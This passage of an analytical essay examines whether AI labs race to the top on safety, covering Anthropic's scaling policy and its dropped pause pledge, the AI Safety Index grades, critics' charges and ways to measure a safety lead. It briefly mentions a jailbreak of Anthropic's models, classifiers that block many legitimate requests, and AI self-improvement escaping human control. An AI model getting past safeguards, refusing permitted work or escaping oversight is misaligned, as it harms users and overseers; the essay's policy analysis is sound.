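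The promise Anthropic made in its Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have changed the company's own behaviour. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later revision of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers gave priority to the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Running the classifiers required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to refuse. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. This benefit didn't depend on competitors, since a company may keep a public promise to avoid embarrassment.

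### How strong the evidence of imitation is

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within a few months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 16 companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a frontier AI safety policy, and four that joined later. Twelve of the 20 have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among those that have not.

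However, the companies may not have been copying Anthropic. METR, the evaluation non-profit, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Karnofsky worked with it to develop and pitch them before he joined Anthropic. The Seoul agreement came out of a summit of governments, which had their own reasons to ask for these policies. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. Anthropic counts these laws as a success, and it may have helped to bring them about. But a company that publishes a policy where the law requires one may be doing so only to comply.

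*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. For instance, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Companies therefore seem to have copied the form of the policy much more readily than its most demanding parts. The scores measure only what companies promise in writing, and some may do more or less in practice.

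Anthropic says some other companies now use classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. But in October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising models that are more permissive about biology (his remarks are reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei concedes that Anthropic's classifiers block many legitimate requests, so some of those customers may only want a model that answers harmless questions, but either way some companies gain business by doing less on this safeguard.

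Outside testing fits the prediction better. Anthropic names the British and American government institutes and METR among its outside testers. In the latest ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, OpenAI overtook Anthropic on risk assessment, partly because it works with a wider range of external testers. A race to the top should produce this kind of overtaking. But government institutes work with both companies, so official pressure could explain the improvement just as well as rivalry.

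However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and lost a contract over it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

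The company's first reason was that it could not tell from its tests when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company in this position can add safeguards as a precaution, but it has little evidence to persuade anyone else.

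Anthropic also pointed to governments that had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and to the difficulty of the later safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protecting a model's weights from the most capable states "currently not possible".

Karnofsky also argues that the new policy encourages honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he expects more candid reports now that a bad finding has milder consequences for the company. However, the threat of having to stop work also gave outsiders a reason to believe that Anthropic would act on what it found. Karnofsky accepts that it is an open question whether the roadmap will motivate staff as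 strongly.

By 2 April, 37 days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals on its roadmap, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to finish an internal report. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, which was sensible, because launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it. A company that sets its own goals and grades its own progress can always choose the easier kind of goal. Outside review may help. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since questioned the methods of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

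The strongest disagreement is about how competitors would respond to a pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing, but each is tempted to race while the others wait. A credible promise can help in that case. Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. On his view, a careful company that stops merely loses its influence. But if he is wrong, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have led others to slow down.

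The record is not enough to settle this, because Anthropic never made the kind of commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled, in which one firm convinces the others that it will go slower. Anthropic could always revise its policy. In its original proposal, METR even suggested a clause that would let a company continue if its competitors were taking unacceptable risks.

The retreat began before Anthropic's change, as Stelling and colleagues had found weakened commitments two months earlier, in December 2025. They also found several companies measuring the risk of their models against the risk that competitors' models already posed. If every company allows itself as much risk as its rivals take, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges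 to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Companies have since said they would accept a pause that bound everyone. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others can verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would end it.

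The slowdown Amodei announced in September 2026 is more promising evidence for a race to the top, because the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed it. But OpenAI had already paused some development in August, so it is hard to tell who was following whom. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that critics suspected other motives, such as limiting competition or cutting spending before the companies went public.

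### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". People who rarely agree signed it, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). A co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, also signed.

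The signatories' main charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. They say Anthropic warns that this could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as adding that Anthropic boasts to investors about self-improvement as a competitive advantage.

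Much of this is on record. Anthropic itself published the change to its pause commitment, and its share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but Amodei says his company argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. Both could be true, since a company can ask for one clause to be tougher and another looser.

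Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct, listed nine actions by Anthropic that he thought contradicted the company's message. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had held back its most capable class of model from February until June 2026, except for selected partners working on cyberdefence, and he thought this had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. It had also refused to sell to companies controlled from China. Amodei defended dropping the pause commitment but agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

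Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei has argued that a race to the top works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. Opponents of competing on safety fear this reasoning. It may be right, since a company with an outdated model could not have shown that classifiers work on a frontier one. But it can justify almost any speed of development, so it needs evidence that being ahead leads others to improve, and so far that evidence is modest.

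Some critics go further and say the concern for safety is a business tactic. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when he first made the charge in 2025, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win rules that only it can easily meet (Fortune, 2026). A duty to meet the highest standard of security would be a better example of such a rule than a duty to publish a safety policy, since twelve companies had already published one. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues sincerely believe what they say. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, instead complains that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's chatbots.

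Safety messages also became more valuable as the companies prepared to sell shares. Analysts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Safeguards adopted for selfish reasons can still work, but the motive makes it more important to measure them independently.

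### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt at such measurement is the Future of Life Institute's Index. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

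| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The leading companies have improved since the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment. In 2024 Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report copied in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Over the most recent half-year, however, four companies' scores fell and only Meta's rose.

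Letter grades make some of these changes look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If the reviewers had graded OpenAI one step higher in one of the six areas, it would have kept its C+. The same change would have raised Anthropic to a B-.

Each of the top three companies got its best grade for sharing information and its worst for preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+. The reviewers called the companies' preparations "entirely inadequate". A company can rank first and still be unsafe, so Anthropic's first place does not contradict the November statement against the company, which Tegmark signed even though his institute ranks Anthropic first.

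The institute admits that it cannot check most of what companies say, or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. It could not assess how well they protect their model weights, because companies seldom disclose this. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

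Some indicators reward cooperation or opinions more than safety. A company gets credit for returning the institute's questionnaire, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably refuse to sign the statement. The Index is also not fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, which ranked Anthropic first too. Both use indicators from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues worked, and SaferAI gave the Index evidence on companies' safety policies.

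Even so, the Index can help funders and customers ask better questions. For example, the reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers. Outsiders can later check whether OpenAI has done this, which is more useful than knowing that its score rose by a tenth of a point.

### Four national strategies

Governments seek different kinds of safety leadership, so a single ranking of countries would mean little.

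| Country | Stated aim | Resources | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Broker a single set of global standards | An additional £120 million for its institute | Grants to 60 alignment projects in eight countries |
| Singapore | Find common ground across borders | A safety institute that also convenes researchers | Research priorities written with American and Chinese scientists |
| United States | Lead in capability, with standards that reflect American values | A proposed $100 million a year for its testing centre | Agreed practices for automated tests |
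| China | Pursue safety and development together | State regulation and a safety institute in Beijing | Voluntary commitments signed by 17 companies |

Britain has invested in testing and research, and wants diplomatic influence in return. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", and plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Britain can only play that role if both sides want an agreement, and President Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in the technology. Britain's expertise also depends on models that other countries control, and its institute briefly lost access to new ones. Its research grants are a safer form of leadership, because no one can take away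 published research.

Singapore has no frontier developer to protect, so rivals accept it more easily as a host, as they did for the Singapore Consensus. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also signed the call for control of frontier models in September, saying that countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground. Hosting talks costs far less than buying computers or building a laboratory, so other small countries could do the same. But Singapore cannot make participants act on the results.

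The United States has the most influence over frontier models, because it can order American companies to withhold or withdraw them. Its 2025 AI Action Plan puts capability first but also supports research on robustness and interpretability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which represents the country in the Network, hosted the December 2025 meeting where members agreed on practices for automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The United States is leading here by helping to set standards, and other countries can benefit from better tests even if they do not share those aims.

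CAISI's future is less certain. A draft bill would give it $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but Congress has not passed it. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, other countries and customers will learn less from American testing.

China's government regulates AI developers through national laws, local rules and technical standards, and Chinese companies have published less about their own plans. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute says these companies' grades in its safety ranking mostly reflect Chinese regulation, and its reviewers called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" on the most extreme risks. Two of the three still scored higher than xAI and Mistral. China's approach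 may produce safeguards that a ranking based on public documents misses, but outsiders cannot confirm this without tests. Research does not yet provide the missing evidence, because studies of companies' safety policies and studies of Chinese AI governance have developed largely in isolation, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Rules alone are not enough to judge how well a country or region leads on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute calls the European Union a leader in regulating AI safety, yet the only European company in the Index came last.

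### How to measure a safety lead

A company or country that claims to lead on safety should be able to say by what measure. Four plausible measures are how well its safeguards perform in tests, how many others use its methods, what share of its research is devoted to safety, and its record of incidents. Each can mislead, and the company or country being measured can influence all of them.

How well safeguards hold up in testing is the measure closest to what the public needs, but there is no agreed scale for it. In June 2026 the US government raised concerns about a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models and restricted the models. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company later asked for a shared industry framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Without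 such a framework, a developer can play down its own failures and a government can exaggerate them.

A developer can also strengthen only the safeguards that testers examine. Suppose a test covers two of ten harmful subjects, and a developer blocks 80% of attacks on each of the ten. It then raises the rate to 99% on the two tested subjects but lets it fall to 75% on the other eight. Its test score rises by 19 points, although its average across all ten subjects falls to 79.8%. Testers can prevent this by choosing some subjects after the developer has finished its work. They should also count false refusals.

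Counting how many others use a method rewards sharing, which most competition does not. But the count is a poor measure of quality, as the low scores of the twelve safety policies show. A company may also take credit for someone else's idea, or publish only what is easy to copy. To make the count fairer, evaluators could ask adopters where they found a method, what they changed, and whether outside tests show that it works for them.

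The share of research spent on safety depends on what counts as safety. The 5% of computing power in Gan's model was an assumption, and none of the Index's 37 indicators measures the real share. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers study misuse and misalignment, a share of 5%. If the company also counts the 150 who train models on human feedback, the share rises to 20%. There is a case for counting them, since such training makes models safer as well as more useful, but this overlap also makes the definition easy to stretch. An auditor could apply one definition to every company and report computing power as well as staff, because a large safety team can do little without computing power. Total spending also matters, since a company that spends 10% of $100 million on safety spends half as much as one that spends 2% of $1 billion.

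Incident counts measure actual harm, but a company that looks harder will find more incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published its most detailed report on misuse so far. It described five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and six involving software for conventional weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). A company that monitors nothing could truthfully report that it knows of no cases. The latest Index records incidents, but tries to be fairer by also judging how the company responds to them.

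Suppose one company has 100 cases of serious misuse a year and detects 60, while another of the same size has 200 and detects 20. If both report everything they detect, the safer company looks three times as dangerous. Outside testers could correct for this by secretly making 20 simulated attempts at misuse on each service. If the first company caught 12 and the second caught two, their detection rates would be about 60% and 10%. Dividing the reported cases by those rates gives the actual totals of 100 and 200. With only 20 attempts the estimates would be rough, and real criminals may be harder to catch than testers, but a company would no longer look more dangerous because it detected more of its misuse.
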